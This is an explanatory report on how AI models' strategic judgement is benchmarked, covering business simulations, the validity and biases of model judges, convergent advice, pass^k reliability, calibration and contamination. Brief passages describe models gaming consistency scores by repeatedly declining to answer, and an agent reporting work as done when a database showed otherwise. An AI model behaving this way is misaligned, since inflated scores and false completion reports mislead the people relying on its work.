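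The choice of goal does not fully explain the results, because the leading models with the new prompt still scored below the smaller models with the original one. Allen and McDonald think the leading models follow instructions too literally. We can also fairly expect a strategist to work out a sensible goal when nobody supplies one. Mari Sako of Oxford argues in the panel debate that strategy begins with framing the problem. By that standard, a model that settles on current profit without considering the alternatives has made a strategic mistake.

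In the other check, the researchers used the simulation's basic mode, which never dismisses the player. GPT-5 and o3 again earned high profits but little revenue from supercapacitors, the new technology, so early dismissal was not the main reason for their imbalance. But GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, came first, and the previous winner, o3-mini, dropped noticeably. o3-mini had often led because its cautious pricing kept it from being dismissed, and in many runs it earned about $50 million from supercapacitors after investing very little in them. Its first place in the main ranking was therefore weak evidence of foresight.

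### The comparison with students

The human results come from 249 second-year MBA students at a leading US university, in five classes between 2018 and 2025. Allen and McDonald used only each student's first full attempt, which took one to two hours. The students' innovation course covered this dilemma, so they probably expected the old technology to decline. The models received no such preparation, so their wins in early 2025 are more impressive and their later losses are weaker evidence against them.

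The students played outside class, without supervision. Those in the last three classes were told not to use AI, but some may have used it anyway. Average revenue fell from $1.43 billion in the 2018 class to $1.16 billion in the 2024 class, but the choice of classes barely changes the comparison with the models. Allen and McDonald treat the student scores as context, not as a controlled comparison.

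The student average is also a modest target. The 249 students made a mean total profit of $62.1 million, with a standard error of $5.1 million. That implies a standard deviation of about $80 million (5.1 × √249), which is larger than the mean, so many students must have made little profit or lost money. A model that beats the average may still be far behind the best students.

### One ability or several

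The dispute over one simulation raises the statistical question of whether benchmarks mostly measure one general ability or whether strategic judgement is separate. Rankings often assume a single scale. Epoch AI, for example, summarises each model's capability in one number, about 156 for GPT-5.4 and 147 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Epoch AI could calculate such a number whether or not a single ability explains the benchmark results.

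Researchers often look for a general ability by measuring how strongly each pair of tests correlates across many models, then finding the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation in scores. For *n* tests, the share of variation it explains is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by *n*. This share ranges from 1/*n*, if the tests are uncorrelated, to 100%, if they are perfectly correlated.

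One combination of Allen and McDonald's three outcome measures explains about 67% of the variation in the models' results and 54% of the variation in the students' results, calculated from the correlations they report. The minimum for three measures is 33%. A single number therefore leaves out about a third of the differences between models even within one simulation, and much of what it leaves out is the trade-off between profit and growth.

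Even if a general factor explained a large share of the variation in scores, strategic judgement could still be a separate ability. If a sample runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, almost all scores rise together because the newer models are better at nearly everything. Among models of similar strength, scores on the same tests may be only weakly correlated. A general factor calculated from science, programming and chat tests also cannot show whether strategy is separate, since none of those tests measures it. Scores may also correlate because the tests share a scoring format, as the comparison by Desai and colleagues suggests.

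To show a separate strategic ability, researchers would need at least two strategy tests that still agree after they have removed the effect of general ability. If *r* stands for a correlation, A and B for the strategy tests and G for a general score, the remaining agreement is:

partial correlation = (*r*AB − *r*AG × *r*BG) / √((1 − *r*AG²) × (1 − *r*BG²))

If two strategy tests have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and 0.8 with general ability, their partial correlation controlling for general ability is only 0.17, so general ability accounts for most of their agreement. If each test's correlation with general ability is instead 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.60, and the tests probably share something else. *GENSTRAT* found that results on different games still correlated after controlling for chat ratings, but skill at games with written rules may not help at a battery company.

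The tests should differ in setting and scoring format, so that agreement between them cannot come from a shared type of grader or interface. Each should have a stated goal, and researchers should fix the scoring weights before they see any results. Researchers also need many models with similar general scores. If GPT-5's successors did well at science but badly in several such simulations, Allen and McDonald's conclusion would be much stronger. If the models' rankings differed from one simulation to the next, the 2025 result would reflect the battery-company simulation more than strategic ability.

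A training experiment could provide more direct evidence. Allen and McDonald propose testing models that have had extra training on strategy cases and teaching notes. If such a model improved in simulations it had never seen, but not in science or programming, it would have gained something that general tests do not measure.

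## Whether graders can recognise a good strategy

A grader who reads a strategy sees the argument for it but not its result. In a maths test this hardly matters, because a sound argument leads to the right number. But a business plan can fail despite being well argued, or succeed even though graders dislike it. Written tests of strategy therefore depend on whether graders, human or machine, can tell from the text which plan will work.

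Most studies check a model judge by comparing its grades with people's, which shows only whether they agree. Suppose three experienced lenders read four bakers' plans for a second shop, and all three rank them A, B, C, D from best to worst. Three years later, A and B have closed, C is getting by, and D has opened a third shop. The lenders had all rewarded detailed sales forecasts, while D's baker had spent the time counting passers-by. A model judge that gave the same wrong ranking as the lenders would have scored 100% for agreement.

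### How closely models match investors and experts

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision Making* measures how closely GPT-3.5 agrees with investors on real plans from a start-up competition at an elite business school. Entrepreneurs submitted 731 plans over ten rounds, and the researchers kept the 138 that consisted entirely of text. Three to five venture capitalists or angel investors had scored each plan on ten criteria, such as the team, the financials and the market. GPT-3.5 scored each plan three times with the same rubric, and the researchers averaged its scores.

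The model's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' average. On a related measure, the model agreed with the investors' average at 0.51, while individual investors agreed with each other at only 0.25. This comparison flatters the model, because averaging cancels out individual quirks. If *r* is the agreement between single judges, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* judges:

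reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.25 and about four judges per plan, the panel's reliability is 0.57. If the judges' errors are independent, a second panel of four investors would correlate with the first at about 0.57, and one extra investor at about 0.38. GPT-3.5 predicted the panel's opinion better than one more investor would have and slightly worse than a second panel, which is a good result for a model now several generations old.

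The model's scores correlated most strongly with investors' scores on the financials (0.57). The correlation was much lower on how innovative the idea was (0.21) and whether the product met a real need (0.24), which both matter a great deal to a start-up's prospects. Investors may disagree with each other most on these two points, which would lower the correlation however well the model judged.

In the same research, 250 people with investing experience compared ten entrepreneurs' plans with versions GPT-3.5 wrote from the same description of the problem. They rated the model's versions 0.14 standard deviations higher on average. The whole advantage came from the five plans a start-up accelerator had rejected, while the two versions of the five accepted plans scored about the same.

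The researchers checked that these ratings were informative by comparing them with the accelerator's decisions. Accepted plans scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher. But the accelerator's decisions were also opinions about the plans, and in neither part of the research did the researchers compare scores with how the start-ups later performed.

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, had language models compare start-up proposals in two studies. One used 60 AI-generated proposals, and the other used 60 that people had entered in a competition. Models from five companies, playing roles such as founder or investor, chose which of two proposals in the same industry was more likely to succeed. Their choices were again compared with human opinion, this time from people whom Allen and McDonald describe as strategy experts.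 Opinion was the only possible standard for the AI-generated proposals, because they did not come from real companies.

Single verdicts from the models were unreliable. *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports how often each model chose the same proposal after researchers swapped the order of the pair. Random choice would give 50%. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 Turbo scored 80.9% in the first study, but GPT-3.5 scored only 29.9% in the second. A score that far below 50% means the model often picked the same position, whichever proposal was in it.

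Pooling many verdicts gave a correlation of about 0.67 with the experts in both studies. Adding more verdicts helped more than varying the models, roles and prompts. The pooled ranking was worse at identifying the experts' favourite proposal, which it matched in five of ten industries in one study and four of ten in the other. With six proposals per industry, random choice would match fewer than two on average. Non-experts matched two in the first study, so the pooled models did better than both.

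The introduction to *Can AI Do Strategy?* cites both projects as early signs that models rival experienced professionals in producing plausible strategic options. "Plausible" is accurate because the graders in both projects judged plausibility.

### Agreeing with people and being right

For questions with a correct answer, researchers can measure agreement and correctness separately. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges in March and April 2026. In MT-Bench, a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers, and its choice counts as right if it matches the choice of human experts. JudgeBench, which includes maths, coding and analysis, bases its labels on whether an answer is objectively correct.

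| Judge | Matches human preference (MT-Bench) | Picks the correct answer (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |

These five models score nearly the same when judged by human preference, but up to 30 points apart when judged by correctness, with the weakest not far above chance. Strategy research so far has only the equivalent of the preference scores, which show how well a model predicts investors' opinions but not how often it picks the plan that will succeed.

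Agreement percentages can also make a judge look better than it is, because two graders will agree on some answers by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Norman and colleagues report a κ of only about 0.48 for judges with 85% agreement on MT-Bench. Correcting for chance agreement is unlikely to explain the whole drop. With two equally common verdicts, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70. The 85% figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while κ probably includes them, so disagreement about ties may explain part of the drop.

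### What sways a model judge

Researchers measure a grader's bias by changing something that should not affect its verdict. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) count how many more verdicts change after such an edit than after resending the same prompt. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37 more verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 more for GPT-4o, both older models. For five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was at most 6.

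The order of answers affected some judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured one position in about 62% of comparisons. It gave almost the same verdicts when the team repeated the test, which shows that a judge can be highly consistent and still biased. The same model grades BusinessCaseBench, but there it marks one answer at a time, so it cannot favour an answer for its position in a pair.

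The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. Across Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, the difference in length between two answers barely correlated with the verdict (below 0.011). *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers with extra words, all five of the 2026 judges rejected it too often. Much depends on what the extra words add. When the shorter answer was an incomplete version of the longer one, the judges in *Judging the Judges* preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

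Tone may matter more for strategy, where a plan is partly an attempt to persuade. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs of answers that both reached the right result, but one explained it more clearly. The 2026 judges picked the clearer answer 94% to 98% of the time, but only 77% to 84% of the time after the team padded answers or rewrote them in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Some of the changed verdicts may be fair, because an angry rewrite can also be less clear. The researchers warn that judgements may depend even more on tone and style when there is no correct answer.

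Judges may also favour their own writing. A higher mark for its own answers does not prove this, since they may be better, so researchers need an independent measure of quality. With human marks as that measure, a simple version of the comparison is:

own-answer bias = (judge's mark − human mark, for its own answers) − (judge's mark − human mark, for other models' answers)

If a judge gives its own answers 8.5 and its rivals' 7.5, while people give the same answers 8.0 and 7.5, half of the judge's one-point lead is bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) used a statistical model based on this comparison and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same company. *Judging the Judges* found no such uniform pattern. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that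 judges favour models from their own family when grading with rubrics, as tests of business cases do.

### Which remedies work

The best-supported remedy for order effects is to ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time, and average the results so that any preference for a position cancels out. Lukassen and colleagues tried this on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. It changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points and doubled the number of queries. All eight models were biased even though every prompt in the test instructed the model to ignore the order.

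Pooling verdicts, as Doshi and colleagues did, removes errors that differ from one verdict to the next but not errors that the judges share. Lukassen and colleagues found many shared errors. The prompts that caused errors in typed decision models were nearly the same ones that did so in the 2026 language models, with a correlation of 0.95. Some emotional rewrites changed almost every language model's verdict, while others changed almost none. On a pair with the first kind of rewrite, all five judges on a panel are likely to make the same mistake.

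Firms that want to use a model judge should therefore test it on their own material. They can rewrite a weak plan in a more confident tone, add an invented citation, or pad it with filler, and see whether the mark goes up. They should make the same changes to a strong plan, because a judge that penalises citations will look accurate if they appear only in weak plans. Lukassen and colleagues found this with typed decision models. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised the typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%.

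These checks can make a judge fairer, but a judge that ignores order, length and tone may still not know which plans succeed.

### When competitors get the same advice

Even a correct grade can mislead if the grader reads each plan on its own. Suppose delivering bread to offices in the baker's town is worth $60,000 a year before costs, and each baker who offers it spends $20,000 on a van and driver. If *n* bakers share the market equally, each earns:

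profit = $60,000 / *n* − $20,000

Suppose one baker delivering to offices would earn $40,000, two would earn $10,000 each, three would earn nothing, and four would lose $5,000 each. Supplying cafés would bring one baker $15,000. A grader who compares the two plans without considering what other bakers do will always prefer office delivery, but supplying cafés is the better choice once one other baker is delivering to offices. If every baker in town asks the same model and follows its top-rated plan, the rating helps make that plan a bad one by sending them all into office delivery.

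Language models seem to give similar advice. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona and summarised by its researchers in *Harvard Business Review*. They asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two approaches to a workplace problem, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace workers' tasks or to support workers. Across 15,000 simulations, the models usually favoured the same option even though the situations differed, a pattern the researchers call "trendslop". In many cases the preference persisted when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons.

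One proposed explanation for the models' choices is their training text, in which a word such as "augmentation" has better associations than "commoditization". This is plausible, but counting the models' choices cannot confirm it. The finding would also be more informative if compared with answers from human consultants, who follow fashions too. Agreement between models does not show that they are wrong, since one option may suit most firms. The evidence against them is that their answers often stayed the same when details of the situation changed.

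Cody Collier's experiment covered more models but asked about everyday life. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports that Collier collected 127,918 answers from 65 models built by 30 companies. Nine in ten answers about what to study recommended computer science. Of the answers that named a place to put $10,000, 98% chose an index fund. When Collier told the models to avoid the obvious answer, they converged on the same second choice. The experiment was one person's project and used no system prompts or memory, but an independent recount of the data found the same pattern with slightly different figures.

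Giving everyone the same advice does more harm in some of these cases than in others. An index fund is about as good for a saver whose neighbour also buys one, but office delivery is much worse for a baker whose neighbour also offers it. Collier found that the answers changed when the question included specific details that nobody else would supply. For a baker, these could be the orders local offices have already placed.

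Most rubrics give no credit for being different from rivals. A simple correction would be to have the grader assume that two competitors have received the same plan, and score only the advantage that would remain.

### Decisions with no correct answer

The trendslop questions show which options models tend to choose but don't measure how good those choices are. Tests on war and foreign policy have the same limit, because nobody can rerun a crisis to see where another decision would have led. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is a benchmark of military decisions that covers legal risk, moral harm and regional bias. It treats strategy as acting on a nation's values as well as winning, and cites earlier work showing that model design choices can change strategic outcomes.

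If one model recommends force in 60% of simulated crises and another in 20%, those figures don't measure how good either model is at strategy. The cautious model did better if the adversary would have backed down anyway, and worse if restraint would have led to an attack, but the simulation's designer decided how the adversary reacts. Governments can still use such figures to check whether a model's tendencies fit their policies, or whether a new version has become more aggressive.

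Some answers are wrong regardless of the outcome. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish between civilians and combatants, so a plan to attack civilians is unlawful even if it wins the battle. A model is also flawed if changing only a country's name changes its recommendation when the name has no bearing on the decision. Tests for these faults can rule out a dangerous adviser, but a model that passes them may still be a poor strategist.

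### Comparing grades with outcomes

The direct way to test whether graders recognise good strategy is to have them mark old plans without knowing the results, then compare their marks with those results. The 138 competition plans already have marks from both investors and GPT-3.5, and they come from ten rounds, so many of the start-ups have had years to succeed or fail. Somebody would still need to find out which ones survived, raised money or made a profit.

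The sample would have to be large, because luck and execution also affect results. With 138 plans, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.24 between marks and success, at the 5% significance level. With all 731, they would have the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.10. Newer models can read images, so they could mark the plans that the original researchers had to leave out.

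Two problems could make graders look better than they are. A model may recognise a start-up that later became well known, so researchers should hide names and products or use a model whose training ended before the results were known. The competition also gave its winners money, so a high mark may have helped cause the success it seems to predict. Leaving out the prize-winners would reduce this effect. Researchers should also give investors the same test, because a model that predicts success weakly may still predict it better than investors do.

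Researchers could test graders more quickly, though more narrowly, with a simulated company. Graders could rank written plans for NovaMind, the software company in *CEO-Bench*, and researchers could then run each plan many times to check the rankings. One plan should be the fixed program that earned more than any model in the July results. A grader with a business-school rubric might well give it a low mark because it does no market research and never negotiates.

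## Whether a high average means consistent performance

Even if graders could always recognise good strategy, a manager could not predict from a model's average score alone how it would do on its next task. A model that averages 90% might succeed at every task nine times in ten, or it might always succeed at 90% of tasks and always fail at the rest. The second model is easier to work with, because a firm can find out which tasks to avoid giving it.

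### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Let *p* be the chance that a model succeeds at a task in any one run. If runs are independent, two measures describe what happens over *k* runs:

pass@*k* = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = average over tasks of *p*^*k*

For a single run, the chance of at least one success and the chance that every run succeeds both equal the average success rate.

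Programmers were already using pass@*k* for code, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^*k* for customer service, where every customer should get the right answer the first time. In that test, a model talks to a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and changes orders or bookings. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks in a single run but only 25% eight times in a row, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes. That result is now out of date, and Artificial Analysis lists two of the test's successors as legacy evaluations.

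The average success rate does not determine pass^*k*, as three imaginary models show:

| Model | Average success | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time at every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds at half the tasks, and 80% of the time at the other half | 90% | almost 100% | 58% |
| Always succeeds at 90% of the tasks, and never at the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

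A model that averages 90% can have anywhere from a 43% to a 90% chance of succeeding at a task eight times in a row. GPT-4o averaged 61%, and its result also fell between the extremes. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 2% of them, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic or very poor on others.

Researchers estimate pass^*k* by running each task more than *k* times and calculating the share of *k*-run combinations in which every run succeeds. If a model succeeds in six of eight runs, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 54%. At least one run succeeds in 27 of the 28 pairs, so the estimate of pass@2 is 96%.

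*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate to separate consistency from ability. However, the ratio still depends on ability. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.81, and one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.25, although each model is equally dependable on every task.

Pass^*k* fits a decision that recurs, such as the baker's weekly flour order, but few firms face the same strategic decision eight times. If the baker asks for help with eight different problems drawn at random from the test, all three models in the table have the same 43% chance of getting all eight right. The third model's advantage is that the baker could learn which problems it always gets wrong.

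Long tasks also require many successes in a row. *Beyond pass@1* studies how pass^*k* falls as tasks get longer, because the tasks in *τ-bench* take only minutes. It cites the evaluation organisation METR, which found that the length of task models complete half the time doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024. A firm would usually want a higher success rate. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of work, a model that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of about an hour and a half.

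### What a few runs can establish

If a model succeeds in all of its *n* runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as the following, at 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model completes three runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 63%. A model that fails 63% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing three runs without a failure (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). A model that survived all three of its runs in *CEO-Bench* could therefore still go bankrupt more than half the time. The limit falls to 26% after ten runs without a failure and below 5% after 59.

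Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes a stricter standard. ThinkingBox, a test from Microsoft, checks the records a model leaves in a database instead of its report that the job is done, and looks for twenty successes in a row. A model that succeeds twenty times in a row at one task could still have a failure rate of 14% on it.

Running each of 200 tasks three times gives a much better estimate of the average, because all 600 results can be pooled. Three runs still provide very little information about any single task. A simulated company is one long task, so there are no results from other tasks to pool.

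*VitaBench* (2025), which tests models on everyday service tasks, ran 32 trials to choose a sensible number of runs. It repeatedly drew smaller sets from those trials and measured how far each set's average fell from the average of all 32. In general, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. *VitaBench*'s method makes larger sets look more accurate than they are, because they contain most of the 32 runs they are compared with. For sets of 20, the squared error comes out about 60% too small.

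### When the best run is the right one to report

The best of several runs shows what a model can achieve, and the average shows what a user should expect from one attempt. Suppose model A finishes every run of a simulated company with $5 million, while model B finishes a third of its runs with $12 million and the rest bankrupt, with nothing.

| | Mean of all runs | Expected best of three | Expected best of ten |
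|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Model B | $4 million | $8.4 million | $11.8 million |

Ranking models by their best run favours B, whose score rises with the number of runs even though the model has not changed. This ranking is therefore fair only if every model gets the same number of runs.

Whether to judge a model by its best result or its average depends on whether the user can discard the failures. A retail chain can open ten trial shops, close the bad ones and expand the best, so one very good result may be worth several small losses. An engineer who can test ten designs before building one can also discard the failures. A baker with savings for only one shop should look at the average and the share of runs that end in ruin.

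### Whether reliability has risen with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability directly. They borrowed four ideas from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where an engineer has to know how a system fails as well as how often:

| Part of reliability | Meaning | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same task brings the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Five runs of each task |
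| Robustness | Performance holds when conditions change | Accuracy with tool failures, new data formats or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Confidence shows when the model is likely to fail | Confidence that the model states after each task, compared with the result |
| Safety | Failures do little harm | How often the model breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how seriously |

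The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 research tasks from GAIA, a test that involves web browsing and files, and on 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. *τ-bench* originally had 50 airline tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks but barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most models coped well with tool failures, but some did noticeably worse when the team reworded the instructions. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, which the team attributes to their having more ways to go about a task.

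The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because averaging it in would barely lower the score of a model that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Comparing these ranges requires some care because robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, was already at least 0.84 for every model and had little room to rise.

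The consistency measure has its own quirks. For each task, the team takes the share of successful runs *p* and calculates:

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 for five successes in five runs, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. Five failures also score 1, so a weak model can be very consistent. The least accurate model in the tracker scores 0.80, while a model that completes 66.5% of its tasks scores 0.69. Using only five runs per task also makes models look more consistent than they are. A model with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but it would average 0.20 over five runs per task because some sets of runs would be lopsided by chance.

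An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton has corrected it, so consistency figures quoted from the first preprint are too low.

These reservations weaken the exact comparison more than the main finding. None of the 15 models scored above 0.87 for outcome consistency, even though the runs used settings meant to minimise randomness where the model allowed them. However, the study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and neither benchmark involves strategy. The newest models it tested also have successors.

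*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, grouped into families of four closely related versions. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly in a single attempt. They succeeded at least once on every family, but consistently on only 85.8% of families on average.

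Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got wrong at least once in four tries, so that figure is not a failure rate for easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception also made up 73% of the wrong answers, which matters less for a written case than for a board presentation full of charts. The results do show that models were still inconsistent in late 2026 on tasks well within their ability.

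### When the question changes but the answer should not

A consistent adviser should give the same recommendation whether a baker asks "Should I sign the lease?" or "Should I turn the lease down?". Invariance tests deliberately reword questions in this way. They suit strategy well because the tester needs only two questions that mean the same thing and doesn't need a correct answer to compare against.

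Artificial Analysis (2026) includes an invariance test, AA-Symmetry, in its Decision Index. The test creates 440 variations of 120 questions by reordering the options, swapping their labels or negating a yes/no question. The index is mainly for typed decision models, whose answers are probabilities. Firms use these models for routine work such as sorting documents and routing customer requests.

The scoring rule from Artificial Analysis gives a question 0 if the preferred option changes between versions. Otherwise, it looks at how much the probability of that option moves. With *K* options, a guess would be right 1/*K* of the time, so the rule first rescales the probability *p*:

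*q* = (*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

score = 1 − (highest *q* − lowest *q*)

Suppose a model gives "sign" a probability of 0.9 in one version of the baker's question and 0.7 in the other. With two options, *q* is 0.8 and 0.4, so the score is 0.6. If the second probability were 0.45, "turn it down" would be the more likely answer in that version, and the model would score 0.

In December 2026, SubQ Snap 1.3 had the highest overall score on the Decision Index, 77 points, one more than d1.3-ultra and Bison 31B, according to Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026). It also had the highest symmetry score, 92, up from 81 for the previous version. Since any change of preference scores 0, the model can have changed its choice on at most 8% of questions. But it was fully consistent on only 69%, which suggests that its confidence often changed even when its choice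 did not.

A model can also be consistent by repeatedly declining to answer. In the November version of the index, Mammoth 27B gave the same answer across variations on 99% of questions, largely because it kept choosing "I don't know". Snap 1.3 similarly improved its score on a set of very hard questions by attempting 22% of them, down from 50%, even though its accuracy fell from 9% to 2%. Declining a question one cannot answer is sensible, but someone who has to make a decision by a deadline needs advice that is informative as well as consistent.

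Combining answers can remove some of the inconsistency, as it can with model judges. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) reports that combining the answers to differently worded prompts cancelled out the bias of ChatGPT and similar tools towards the first option. If the combined answers still split evenly, the baker has learned that the model does not favour any option.

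### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Inconsistency would be less of a problem if users could tell from a model's stated confidence which answers were likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Good calibration alone does not identify the wrong answers. Suppose two models each judge 100 leases and get 80 right. The first states 80% confidence every time. The second states 95% confidence on 80 leases and gets 76 of them right, then states 20% confidence on the other 20 and gets four right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's confidence scores help identify which leases need another look. Researchers call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination, and measure it as the chance that a model gives higher confidence to a success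 than to a failure.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved markedly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate model in Princeton's tracker scored 0.54 for discrimination, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A user could have relied more on its overall success rate than on its confidence in any particular answer.

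The Decision Index gives credit for calibration as well as accuracy. If *p* is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer, and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is:

Decision Score = 50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²)

A wrong answer scores 9.5 at 90% confidence and 37.5 at 50%, so a model can make up for lower accuracy by being less confident when it is wrong. In one test, each model had to answer 15 questions about a document and passed only if every answer was right. Clef passed 36% of the documents and Celeris-1.1 Decision passed 24%, but the two had the same Decision Score because Clef was much more overconfident.

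The score is an average over every confidence level at which a firm might decide to act, but a firm has to pick one. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, observe that many people leave the threshold at 50% without checking whether it suits their task. The right level depends on what is at stake:

act if confidence > loss if wrong / (loss if wrong + gain if right)

If the second shop would earn the baker $100,000 if it succeeds and lose $300,000 if it fails, the baker should sign the lease only if the chance of success is above 75%. If a model's estimate is 80% but the true chance is 60%, a baker who relies on it would sign a lease with an expected loss of $60,000. The baker can't detect this overconfidence from one lease, because that requires comparing the model's estimates with the results of many similar decisions.

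### When a person can choose among drafts

Inconsistency matters less if a person reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues accept that inconsistent suggestions are usually just annoying when someone has to approve them, and note that programmers widely use AI coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. A model that fails unpredictably at one task in ten may be a useful assistant, though Rabanser and colleagues would not let it work alone. Variation is even an advantage in brainstorming, because repeated ideas add nothing.

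Suppose each draft of a plan has a 60% chance of being sound. If errors are independent, three drafts include at least one sound plan 94% of the time. The manager benefits only by recognising it, because someone who picks at random still ends up with a sound plan 60% of the time. If a reviewer accepts a share *a* of sound drafts and a share *b* of unsound ones, then:

share of accepted drafts that are sound = 0.6*a* / (0.6*a* + 0.4*b*)

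A reviewer who accepts 90% of sound drafts and 10% of unsound ones ends up with a sound plan 93% of the time. If the same reviewer accepts half of the unsound drafts, the figure drops to 73%.

Review therefore works when errors are visible and easy to catch. A programmer can run a test in seconds, and a manager can check a break-even calculation in minutes. Review works badly when checking a plan means repeating the market research, or when every draft contains the same mistake, such as overlooking the supermarket across the road. The baker can catch a wrong rent figure by reading the lease, but may not discover an overestimate of winter sales until after the first winter, with nine years of rent still to pay.

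## Whether the score reflects reasoning, recall or the set-up of the test

A model can give the same good answer every time because it remembers the answer. Its score then overstates how well it would handle a problem nobody has written about. Scores also depend on the instructions, tools and thinking time the tester provides, so two teams can get different results from the same model on the same task.

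### Three ways to know the answer in advance

The test may have been in the training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes between the exact text, a paraphrase, the source document without the question, and later discussion of the test. Any of these can raise a score. But a model can store a test item without using it, so finding a copy does not show how much it helped.

Searches for copies can also miss contamination. Patel and colleagues found no copies of their cases, but they had searched only for three random snippets of five to ten tokens for each case and its solution. This would miss a student's summary of the case, and paraphrased test items can inflate scores too. Another common check is to give the model the first part of a question and test whether it can complete the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) shows that this check can miss contamination and can also indicate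 it where there is none. For example, a model may complete a predictable sentence it has never seen.

Even if a question is new, the outcome may be in the model's training data. Suppose a researcher writes a question asking for advice to Nokia in 2007, when it was the world's largest phone maker and Apple had just launched the iPhone. The model recommends moving quickly to touchscreens and attracting app developers. This is good advice, but it is also the lesson that many later articles drew from Nokia's decline. A strategist in 2007 had to weigh it against Nokia's huge sales of ordinary phones and the chance that few people would pay for an iPhone, whereas the model was trained on accounts of what happened. If the person who wrote the rubric also knew the outcome, the rubric gives credit for advice based on hindsight.

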